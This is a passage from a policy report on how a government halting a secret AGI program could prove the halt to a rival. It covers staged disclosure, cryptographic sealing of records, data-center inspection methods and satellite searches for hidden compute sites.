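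A chip total is a good candidate for release by this test. If the rival learns that the state has 300,000 H100-equivalents, it would still need years to build a matching supply. An unpublished training method is a poor candidate because the rival could copy it within weeks. Whether to release locations depends on whether the rival already knows them. If it does, the state loses little by confirming them. If it doesn't, the rival can respond simply by adding the coordinates to a target list.

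A cautious government might therefore publish its current capacity and the limits it has placed on it, such as the removed transformers, but keep the history of its training runs secret. The rival mainly needs to know what the program can do from now on, though it would still want some idea of how close the program had come to a decisive capability.

### The case for silence

A government might do better to disclose nothing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let a big power inspect. The big power has to allow for the possibility that the small one is armed, so doubt can substitute for the weapons. The small power then has less reason to pay for arms, and proliferation becomes less likely. For AI, this suggests that a state could stop scaling, stay silent, and keep some of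 the respect that a running program would bring.

But Baliga and Sjöström also find that ambiguity can lead to serious mistakes and does not always protect the small country from attack. Ambiguity works best when the rival fears what the state could do if attacked. An unfinished AGI program does little to create that fear, because the state cannot use it to retaliate until it produces something useful, and the rival has reason to attack now because it expects that to happen soon. Silence will not convince a rival that the program has halted, and a rival that fears a running program much more than a war will hold back only if it is nearly sure that it has.

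The calculation is harder with more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack preemptively if the country seemed to be growing strong. Suppose the first attacks when it thinks there is less than a 30 percent chance that the program is running, and the second when it thinks the chance is more than 60 percent. If the state discloses nothing and both put the chance at 50 percent, neither attacks, but proof of a halt would lead the first to attack. If the second instead attacks at anything above 10 percent, no shared estimate would deter both, and the state would have to reassure the second in private. The paper's result also depends on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is, because ambiguity doesn't work against a government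 that already knows whether the program is running.

Another argument for secrecy comes from models of AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's chance of winning rises with its capability and falls with the care it takes over safety, and the winner's carelessness may cause a disaster for everyone. In this model, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

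A version with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and its safety level ranges from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and each team regards losing as no better than disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, because more care would reduce their chances of winning too much. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead. The average lead is one third, so average safety falls to 0.33 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Teams that learn they are far apart become safer, but more teams learn that they are close.

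Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but need not be certain to. States that discover a wide gap may compete less, while those that discover a narrow one may cut back on safety to get ahead.

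In these models, no team can stop racing, prove that it has stopped, or attack another team, so the models can't be used to judge whether news of a halt would be dangerous. In a two-state race, a believable halt would remove the leader's reason to cut corners. The models are relevant to the danger of publishing how far the program had got, particularly if another state is close behind it or if two others are still racing each other. That danger is another reason to release information about present capacity before information about past training runs.

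### What the United States released about its nuclear weapons

The United States has declassified some comparable secrets without obvious harm. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an "openness initiative" by revealing 204 unannounced nuclear tests, along with figures for plutonium production. In 1996 her department published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which disclosed that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 metric tons of plutonium since 1944 and described what had happened to it.

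About 2.8 tons of plutonium, or 2.5 percent of the total, appeared as "inventory differences", the gap between the amount in the records and the amount the department could measure. That is enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as sufficient for one. Such gaps are normal in an industry that began in wartime with poor instruments, and publishing the number probably made the rest of the accounts more believable. An AI program would also have gaps, from lost logs and crashed runs, but they would be harder to excuse. At one example site, 2.5 percent of a year's computing capacity is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 30 training runs at the low limit.

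Plutonium production also leaves physical traces. Decades later, scientists can estimate how much plutonium some reactors made by measuring changes in their graphite. A chip keeps no comparable record of its past calculations, so verifying an AI program's history depends much more on its paperwork.

In May 2010 the Pentagon announced that the US stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September. Outside analysts had already estimated the number to within about 2 percent, so keeping it secret had protected very little. The government mentioned several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement but did not include them in the figure. A chip total could mislead in the same way if it omitted machines in storage. Britain published a ceiling of 225 warheads later that month, but China did not follow with a figure of its own.

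The United States still had thousands of warheads when it made these releases, so publishing the count revealed no weakness. The releases were also easy to stop. The first Trump administration stopped publishing yearly stockpile figures, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021. Declassification can also reveal secrets by accident. In 1998, after agencies had mistakenly released nuclear weapons data in old files, Congress ordered a plan to prevent further mistakes, which led to slow page-by-page reviews. An AI program that opened its records in a hurry could accidentally reveal a training method.

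### Sealing a record now and opening it later

A government that is not ready to publish its account can still commit to a version that it cannot change later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a way to do this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. American negotiators wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea did not want to hand over a list that could be used to target them if the talks failed.

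The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short fingerprint, typically 256 binary digits long. Changing one character of the document changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a good fingerprint to the document, or to find two documents that share one. An AI program could use it like this:

1. For each site and each month, officials write a record of the location, chips, power use, and computation spent on training and inference.
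2. They add a long secret random number to each record. Without it, a rival could guess the contents, for example by trying every plausible chip count until the fingerprint matched.
3. They add a number that an outside party has just generated, which shows that they did not seal the record earlier.
4. They calculate a fingerprint for each record, then combine the fingerprints in pairs, and combine the results in pairs, until only one is left.
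5. They publish that last fingerprint, which commits the state to every record beneath it.
6. When they later open a record, they release it with the few fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation. For 120 records, seven are enough, and they reveal nothing about the other 119.
7. Each new declaration includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so the state is bound to the whole series.

Records can also have layers that the state opens one at a time. It might first open the layer with a site's location and later the one with its chip count, at the pace diplomacy allows.

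Philippe and colleagues gave each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea its own entry in the declaration, whether or not it held a site. If the United States grew suspicious of a building, North Korea could prove whether it had declared that spot without revealing any other entry. If it had not declared the spot, a special inspection would have to follow. A grid of the same resolution over the mainland United States would need about five million points, which a computer could easily handle.

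The main advantage of sealing the account early is that a state that wants to lie does not yet know which lies its rival can expose. The rival may have a satellite image from March, or an engineer who has defected, and a state that saw this evidence before writing its account could make the account fit.

How the state chooses what to open matters as much, because if it is free to choose, it will open its most favorable records. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) shows how a state could give up that choice without needing a partner. In its example, a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes a list of all the silos and the fingerprints of a secret list of 200 empty ones. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, selects a silo from the secret list. A day later, the state opens that silo for commercial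 satellites to photograph, which leaves too little time to remove a missile first. After ten years, the state would have revealed only 20 empty silos.

A random draw could select which months of the sealed records to open. Suppose three sites have 40 monthly records each and the state has falsified 12 of the 120. If ten are opened, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them is false. If the state has falsified only one, the chance is 8 percent, and one month at one site is long enough for a training run of nearly 10^26 FLOP. In either case, the draw helps the rival only if it can recognize a false record.

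A fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since the state sealed it, but not that the record was true when sealed. A program could seal invented logs or leave a site out. Philippe and colleagues therefore rely on inspections to test whether the declaration is correct and complete. More advanced cryptography does not solve this problem. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about secret data without showing the data. A halted program could use one to prove that its sealed monthly totals add up to less than the FLOP limit, but the proof would be valid even if the totals were false.

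The state can also refuse to open the sealed records, or a later government can delete them and the secret random numbers, making the published fingerprint worthless. Publishing the schedule for opening the records along with the fingerprint would help, because a missed date would then be a visible breach. Leaving copies with the congressional committees would make the records harder to destroy, provided the committees are allowed to know that the program existed.

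## Letting a rival check the known sites without exposing secrets

A state can seal a false record as easily as a true one, so its rival will eventually want inspectors to visit the declared sites and measure what the chips there are doing. How much the inspectors have to see depends on what the state still uses each site for.

| What remains at the site | What inspectors must establish | What they need |
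|---|---|---|
| No chips, because the state has removed or destroyed them | The right chips went and none came back | A count, a witnessed destruction, later visits |
| Chips that are switched off | No chip is running | Seals, cameras and an electricity meter |
| Chips that only run existing models | The chips do nothing else | Constant measurement, and samples of the work |
| Chips that also do research and small training runs | Every run stays below the limit, and no run secretly continues another | All of the above, plus records of training code, data and intermediate models |

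Each additional activity allowed at a site removes a simple sign of cheating. If the building must be empty, any AI chip in it is a violation. If chips may stay but must be switched off, any large use of power is a violation. Once chips may run, inspectors have to find out what they are computing. If some training is also allowed, clear evidence of training doesn't establish a violation until inspectors know how large the run was and which model it changed.

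### Chips that are gone or switched off

A state's claim that it has destroyed its chips is the easiest to check. Inspectors count the chips, note their serial numbers, test a random sample to confirm that they are working chips of the declared type, and watch a machine crush all the chips. If 1 percent of a site's 100,000 chips were dummies, testing 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The rival learns only how many chips the site had and of what kind, which the state may have already published. If the state stores the chips instead, someone also has to watch the warehouse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately with current technology.

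When the chips stay in place, engineers open the main breakers or remove transformers. Inspectors put numbered seals on the breakers and racks, point cameras at the doors and aisles, and connect their own meter to the incoming supply. To reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, the state would have to run about 960 H100s, which would draw 1.4 megawatts in a building that should need power only for lights, cameras and humidity control. A hundred H100s would draw about a tenth of that, so the seals matter more than the meter for detecting small, slow runs. None of this equipment has access to the chips' data. False alarms would come mostly from mishaps, such as a failed camera or a seal damaged by a technician, and recounting the chips would resolve many of them.

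The drawback of switching machines off is that they can be restarted quickly. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges at its Fordow site as long as it put no uranium in them. In November 2019 Iran began feeding them uranium gas, and inspectors soon confirmed this but could not prevent it.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power as a fallback wherever other checks leave doubt, and shutting down the whole site as a last resort. They note that gathering chips in a few buildings helps, because an operator can then cut the power to all of them from a single point.

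### A site that still runs models

A government that stops scaling will probably want to keep running its existing models, so inspectors will have to check chips that are in use. The available methods differ in what they reveal to the rival and in how well developed they are.

| Method | What it measures | What the rival learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's power supply | Regular rises and falls in power | When the site is busy | Works in simulation |
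| Sensors on chips' power cables | The current that one chip draws | The type of work, and possibly more | Tests on single chips |
| Limits on links between chips | Nothing; they cap how much data can pass | The layout of the network | Mostly existing parts |
| Network taps with reruns | Whether outputs match the declared model | Fingerprints of the traffic, and a pass or fail | Pilot under construction |
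| Memory tests | Whether a chip's memory holds what the state says | Memory size and response times | Early experiments |
| Security features in chips | What software a chip ran | Whatever the chip reports | On sale, but not built to resist a hostile state |

#### Measuring power

Large training runs draw power in a regular cycle that inference lacks. The chips calculate together, then exchange their results, and power use drops during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter on the building's power supply can detect it.

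Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It needs only two meter readings a second. On simulated data, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows, or about three a day at one site. Judging a whole day's readings together cuts false alarms to 0.1 percent of days, or about one a year across the three example sites, and still catches at least 87 percent of runs that use the best disguise the paper tested. In small experiments, that disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation for the same result.

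These figures come from a model of a data center, and a real data center may be noisier. Because the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, other work with a similar cycle can set it off. The method also covers only training in which the chips work in step.

Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and told training apart from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier like this learns from examples of training, so it may miss kinds of training its designers did not think of.

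*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, training a monitor only on permitted work so that it flags anything else. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. With a sensor on every chip at a 100,000-chip site, that rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once.

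This monitor depends entirely on its recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But the monitor could miss hidden training, with no sign of a problem, if the recording itself contained some training. Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recording is made, and probably redo it whenever the state changed its models. The test also used a model of only 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the trillion-parameter example.

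Power is a much weaker guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an Nvidia A100 used for one operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. The same energy reading can therefore result from very different amounts of work. In the worst case, power alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. The strictest additional checks they considered, which include rerunning the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9 percent. One example site could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations a month at peak speed. If the same percentage applied there, the site could hide 1.5 × 10^25 operations that month, enough for 15 training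 runs at the low limit of 10^24.

#### Limiting the links between chips

Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging corrections to all its parameters, while chips that serve users mostly exchange text. Inspectors could use this difference by replacing the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones and sealing the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and connections out of the group that have only enough capacity for text. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the state's code.

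*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) considers a cap of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack of about 100 H100-equivalents. It estimates, from the amount of text that Google processes, that ordinary inference needs about 20 kilobytes a second. Copying a one-terabyte model between racks takes 2.5 seconds over today's fastest cables, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, but would take almost four months under the cap.

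A cap prevents large pretraining runs instead of detecting them, so false alarms are rare. But the state could not use the site for video, or for any model too large to fit in one group. The cap also does little to enforce a low compute limit. A single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, although it would need more than 600 years to reach 10^27.

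A longer-term solution would be chips that can run models but not train them. MIRI points out that a determined state might manage to train on the chips that companies now sell for inference, so designers would have to build the restriction in. The state would then have to replace every chip at the site.

#### Rerunning samples of the work

Inspectors can also check whether the site's outputs really came from the models that the state declared. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this could work without showing the rival any of the data:

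1. On every cable that leaves a group of chips, inspectors install an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that copies the light passing through.
2. A simple device turns the copied traffic into fingerprints, with the same kind of hash function that can seal a state's records, and sends only the fingerprints to the rival.
3. The state keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part contains.
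4. The rival picks fingerprints at random, and the state delivers the matching traffic to a sealed room on the site.
5. Computers in the room check that the traffic matches the fingerprints, run the declared model on the same input and compare the outputs.
6. The room reports a pass, or the fingerprints of the items that failed.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the second step that also removes any signals hidden in the timing of the traffic. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

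Rerunning only a random sample of the site's outputs keeps the work manageable. If 1 percent of the outputs did not come from the declared model, rerunning 459 would give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. But technical faults can make legitimate outputs fail the check too. If that happened to one output in a thousand, a batch of 459 would produce at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time.

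Many checks would fail because of rounding. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying order and round as they go, so the same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Inspectors then have to tolerate small mismatches, and the state could hide other data in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoided these mismatches by imitating every rounding step on an ordinary processor, which reproduced the chip's outputs exactly. This requires details such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled at once. The demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the software is still slow.

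#### Three demanding conditions

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the chips did the declared work, not that they did nothing else. This is the main concern in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, whose author spent about a week on the question. The paper concludes that the prototypes then available would hardly slow training, in large part because reinforcement learning needs far less communication than pretraining. The author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if inspectors met at least one of three conditions.

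| Condition | What it would prevent | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory | Large amounts of secret work on declared chips | Early experiments with memory tests |
| Wipe the chips' memory every few minutes | Undeclared models staying on the chips | A full wipe would take tens of minutes |
| Rerun outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data | Results of secret work leaving the site | About 1 percent in earlier prototypes; exact reruns of a small model |

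To the author's knowledge, nobody had prototyped a demonstration that met any of these thresholds. But a later note in the same article says that memory tests and reruns are probably workable, and that some of these measures would probably have prototypes within a few months.

The second condition looks the least practical. Inspectors fill a chip's memory with random data, then quickly ask for random pieces of it to prove that the memory holds nothing else. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, this would take tens of minutes for a few hundred chips, and hours if the disks are included. A site that had to repeat it every few minutes would have no time left to run models.

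Exact reruns bring the third condition closer to being met. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted out racks of H100 servers as a testbed. There, a government-funded red team, a group that tries to break the checks, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects but reports no results from either.

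The 95 percent in the first condition is enough for a halt with a high limit but not for one with a low limit. At one example site, the remaining 5 percent comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for five training runs at the low limit. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the remaining 5 percent at all three sites combined would take more than five years to add up to one forbidden run. A state that wants to keep running models while promising a low limit would need much more precise accounting than anyone has demonstrated.

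#### Asking the chips themselves

Chips could also provide evidence of their own work. Many new AI chips can block startup unless their basic software is approved, and can produce a signed record of which software they ran. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the rival would have to trust the chips' designer and manufacturer, and the state might have to replace chips whose security is too weak.

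Chips already report their power and memory use, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to recognize training. Kimpson reports that the method is 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but that its accuracy falls as low as 43 percent against one kind of disguised training. The readings also come from hardware that the state controls, so a rival has less reason to trust them than readings from its own sensor.

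Another idea is to set the chip a timed puzzle, because a chip that is busy with secret work will answer late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, A and B, for this. The inspector can check the answer C without repeating the work, by choosing a random column of numbers r and testing whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the chip performs about 2 × 10^12 operations and the inspector about 6 × 10^8, roughly 3,300 times fewer. The puzzle tests only whether the chip had spare capacity at that moment, so inspectors would have to set puzzles often and at unpredictable times.

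### When small training runs are allowed

If the state is allowed to train models below a limit, inspectors have to check the size of each training run and the total for each model. The usual proposal is for the state to prove how it produced each model. *OVIG* (2026) describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. A checker starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. If a run has 1,000 such intervals and the state has falsified a tenth of them, repeating 44 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding a false one, using less than 5 percent of the original computation.

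Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, because a small rounding difference in one step affects all the later ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts results that match within a tolerance. Tightening the tolerance makes cheating harder but causes honest runs to fail more often.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repetition and reveal nothing about the model, but they are still slow. According to the system overview, one method took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 word fragments. Running the model on them would take the same chip about half a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proof times from minutes to milliseconds by checking random parts of the calculation, but its answer is therefore only approximate, and the method covers inference,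 not training.

Proof-of-learning also exposes more than any other check. The saved copies, the code and the data are the program's most valuable secrets, and all have to enter the room where the checking takes place. The check shows that a declared run was as small as the state said, but not that it was the only run, so inspectors still need all the measurements they would need at a site running only inference.

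### Getting an answer without seeing the data

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. They use an information barrier, a device that processes the secret data and shows inspectors only the result both sides have agreed to reveal. An American system called CIVET measured an object's radiation, analyzed it with jointly developed software on simple hardware, and displayed only whether the object had passed.

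A similar barrier could stand between the sensors at a data center and the rival, because raw recordings can reveal more than the type of work. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out the design of an AI model from a chip's magnetic emissions. If the recordings stay on site and the rival receives only one pass-or-fail result per site per day, the results from three sites total 1,095 bits a year, equivalent to about 137 letters of text.

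Both sides have to trust the device that gives the answer. The host fears it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear the host has rigged it to say "pass". Opening the device cannot rule out tampering, since researchers have built malicious circuits that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The system overview reports that three decades of nuclear research produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond very simple devices.

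An alternative design replaces the shared computer with three, supplied separately by the host, the rival and a third party. All three run the same check, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as the optical splitters and one-way links. A party could still rig its computer to send a signal by producing wrong answers, so the parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to accept. The design has not yet gone through the engineering tests and simulated attacks that its author says it needs.

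Working tools exist for less sensitive secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code, which then ran on private data from more than one organization without revealing that data to the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says this approach could already work at scale for commercial models. It relies on confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even from the machine's owner. Harack doubts that this would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because it was not designed for that. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data center that both sides control jointly. A halting government would then have to let its most secret data leave its own buildings, which the design in the system overview is meant to avoid.

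Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around checks based on chips, taps and sensors until research has advanced considerably. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of development, but that physical access can often replace these methods. A state that wants to convince a rival in 2026 or 2027 would therefore have to let more people into its sites, or switch off more chips, than it would later.

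### When the building also holds military work

Admitting inspectors is hardest for a secret program, whose chips may share a building with intelligence or military work. The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for a similar situation, called managed access rules. Under the convention, one member can demand a visit to another at short notice, which is called a challenge inspection. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and have inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in some other way. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real dispute.

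Even with the racks covered, a rival could tell from a power meter that analysts were unusually busy the week before a military operation. The state could keep the readings behind an information barrier and release the results only after a delay, although a delay also gives a cheating state more time. Reruns are more difficult because the samples would include classified questions and answers, and the check would take place in a room with a computer that the rival built. Many governments would refuse this even if the room had never leaked information.

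In a special access program, only a few people would be cleared to escort the inspectors and answer their questions, and the rival would also learn their faces and perhaps their names. The inspectors' equipment could carry hidden microphones or transmitters, so the host would want to examine it first or choose at random from several identical sets.

The simplest solution is to divide the building. The military work gets its own walled area, power supply and slow outside link, and inspectors check only how many chips are inside and how much electricity they use. The rival has to assume that those chips might be training, and how many it can tolerate depends on the limit the state has promised. In a year, about 80 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, 800 could perform 10^25, and nearly 80,000 could perform 10^27. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, most of an example site could stay closed to inspectors,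 but with a limit of 10^24, the closed area could hold only about one rack. The state would then have to move nearly all its military work elsewhere or accept that the rival will not be sure about the site.

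## Giving evidence that there is no second program

Even if inspectors confirm that every chip at the three declared sites has stopped, the rival could still suspect a fourth site. Ruling out a second program is harder than checking particular machines at a known address, because inspectors would have to know about every large computer in the country, every company that might be working for the state, and every ally that might host the work. The halting state can't show them direct proof, so it can only help the rival search and hope that, if the search finds nothing, the rival concludes there is no second program.

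A state that admits to a secret AGI program also shows that it can hide one, which makes it harder to prove that there isn't a second. Its officials' denials also carry less weight, because special access rules keep people in one program from learning about others. An official who denies that a second program exists may sincerely believe this and be mistaken.

A second program might use a hidden data center, rent chips in a well-known one, or consist of a few dozen researchers with very little hardware. Satellites could help find the hidden data center but are useless for finding the researchers, whose work is more likely to be revealed by one of them.

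### How far a clean search should change a rival's mind

Let h be the probability that the rival gives to a hidden program before it searches, and d the chance that the search would find such a program if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

h × (1 − d) / [h × (1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose the rival starts by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the state has a hidden program. Out of 100 states in this position, 30 would have a hidden program and 70 would not. A search that finds 70 percent of hidden programs would expose 21 of the 30 and miss nine. That would leave 79 states with clean results, nine of which are cheating, so a clean result would lower the rival's estimate to about 11 percent. A search that finds only 20 percent would miss 24 of the 30, leaving 94 states with clean results. A clean result would then barely change the rival's estimate, lowering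 it to about 26 percent.

| Chance that the search would find a hidden program | Probability after a clean search, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 70% | 11% | 31% |
| 90% | 4% | 13% |
| 98% | 0.8% | 3% |

The last column is for a rival that treats the first secret program as evidence of others. Even a search with a 90 percent chance of finding a second program, if one exists, leaves that rival with real doubt.

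Under the earlier rule, if war would be a tenth as bad for the rival as a running secret program, an attack looks worthwhile until the rival puts the chance that such a program exists below 10 percent. If its estimate starts at 30 percent, a search that finds nothing will lower it that far only if the search had about a 74 percent chance of finding a program that was there. If war would be a hundredth as bad, the estimate must fall below 1 percent, which requires a search with a nearly 98 percent chance.

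The value of d that matters is the rival's own estimate. A state may know that it has no second program and may have opened every site it can think of, but this does little good if the rival believes the search would have missed a hidden one. Nobody can measure d directly, but the evidence on satellites, chips and people suggests where it is high and where it is close to zero.

### Satellites and power records

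The research group Epoch AI maps AI data centers, and its *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish them in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, so a rival can check what a state says about a site's history. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* did this for commercial sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match activity at the sites.

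Images are cheap enough for a wide search. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million, although the sharper images analysts need would cost more. Images don't show the chips, so analysts have to infer computing capacity from the cooling and power equipment outside. The Federation's study also deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may be in existing buildings or in cities, without the same visible equipment.

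Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable by their cooling equipment if nobody has deliberately concealed them. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but gives off so much heat that it usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so even 3 percent is a lot, and analysts also have to look at the size and arrangement of the towers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like the chillers on a hospital or supermarket.

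The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one open-source classifier and a small sample. The classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer, identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 megawatts could also be partly luck. If a sample contained 30 large sites, for example, a classifier that misses almost one in ten would still have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

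Deliberate concealment has a larger effect on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but that nobody can fully rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. A rival that trusts satellites to find an ordinary 50-megawatt data center should therefore use a much lower value of d for one that a government is trying to hide.

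Other kinds of physical evidence have similar limits:

- Electricity records can reveal a building that draws a lot of power day and night. At 10 megawatts, however, it has plenty of company among smelters, paper mills, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The rival would also need records from utilities that the halting state regulates.
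- Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but only with permission to fly over. A halting state could grant this, as members of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty did for one another. A closer look adds little when the equipment on the roof is ordinary.
- Intercepted internet traffic is a weak guide, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site.
- Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so they can help to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

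The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. Satellites are the obvious candidate because agencies can use them without permission.

### What an undetected site could train

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month and 10^26 in ten months, using the earlier formula for total FLOP. Whether that is alarming depends on what the rival fears. The table compares this site, and one ten times larger, with some proposed limits and known models. The figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is an outside estimate.

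| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed ban | 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 days | 21 hours |
| The trillion-parameter example | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Highest proposed ban | 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months |

The smaller site, with 10,000 chips, could not keep up with the leading companies. If their largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the middle of 2026. A run of that size would take the smaller site 20 years, but a site with 100,000 chips would need only two. A rival that mainly fears losing a race to train the largest models could probably accept uncertainty about 10,000 chips, but not about 100,000.

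But if a program has promised the lowest limit, the smaller site could break that promise ten times a month. The site could also start with a copy of the first program's best model. It could then exceed the draft treaty's limit on post-training in about seven hours, or use its chips to run the model as a researcher.

The amount of computing that 10 megawatts can support is also growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would support about 22,900 then. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, a site at the 10-megawatt detection limit in 2028 could do the work of nearly 25 sites that use the same power today.

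### Counting chips instead of buildings

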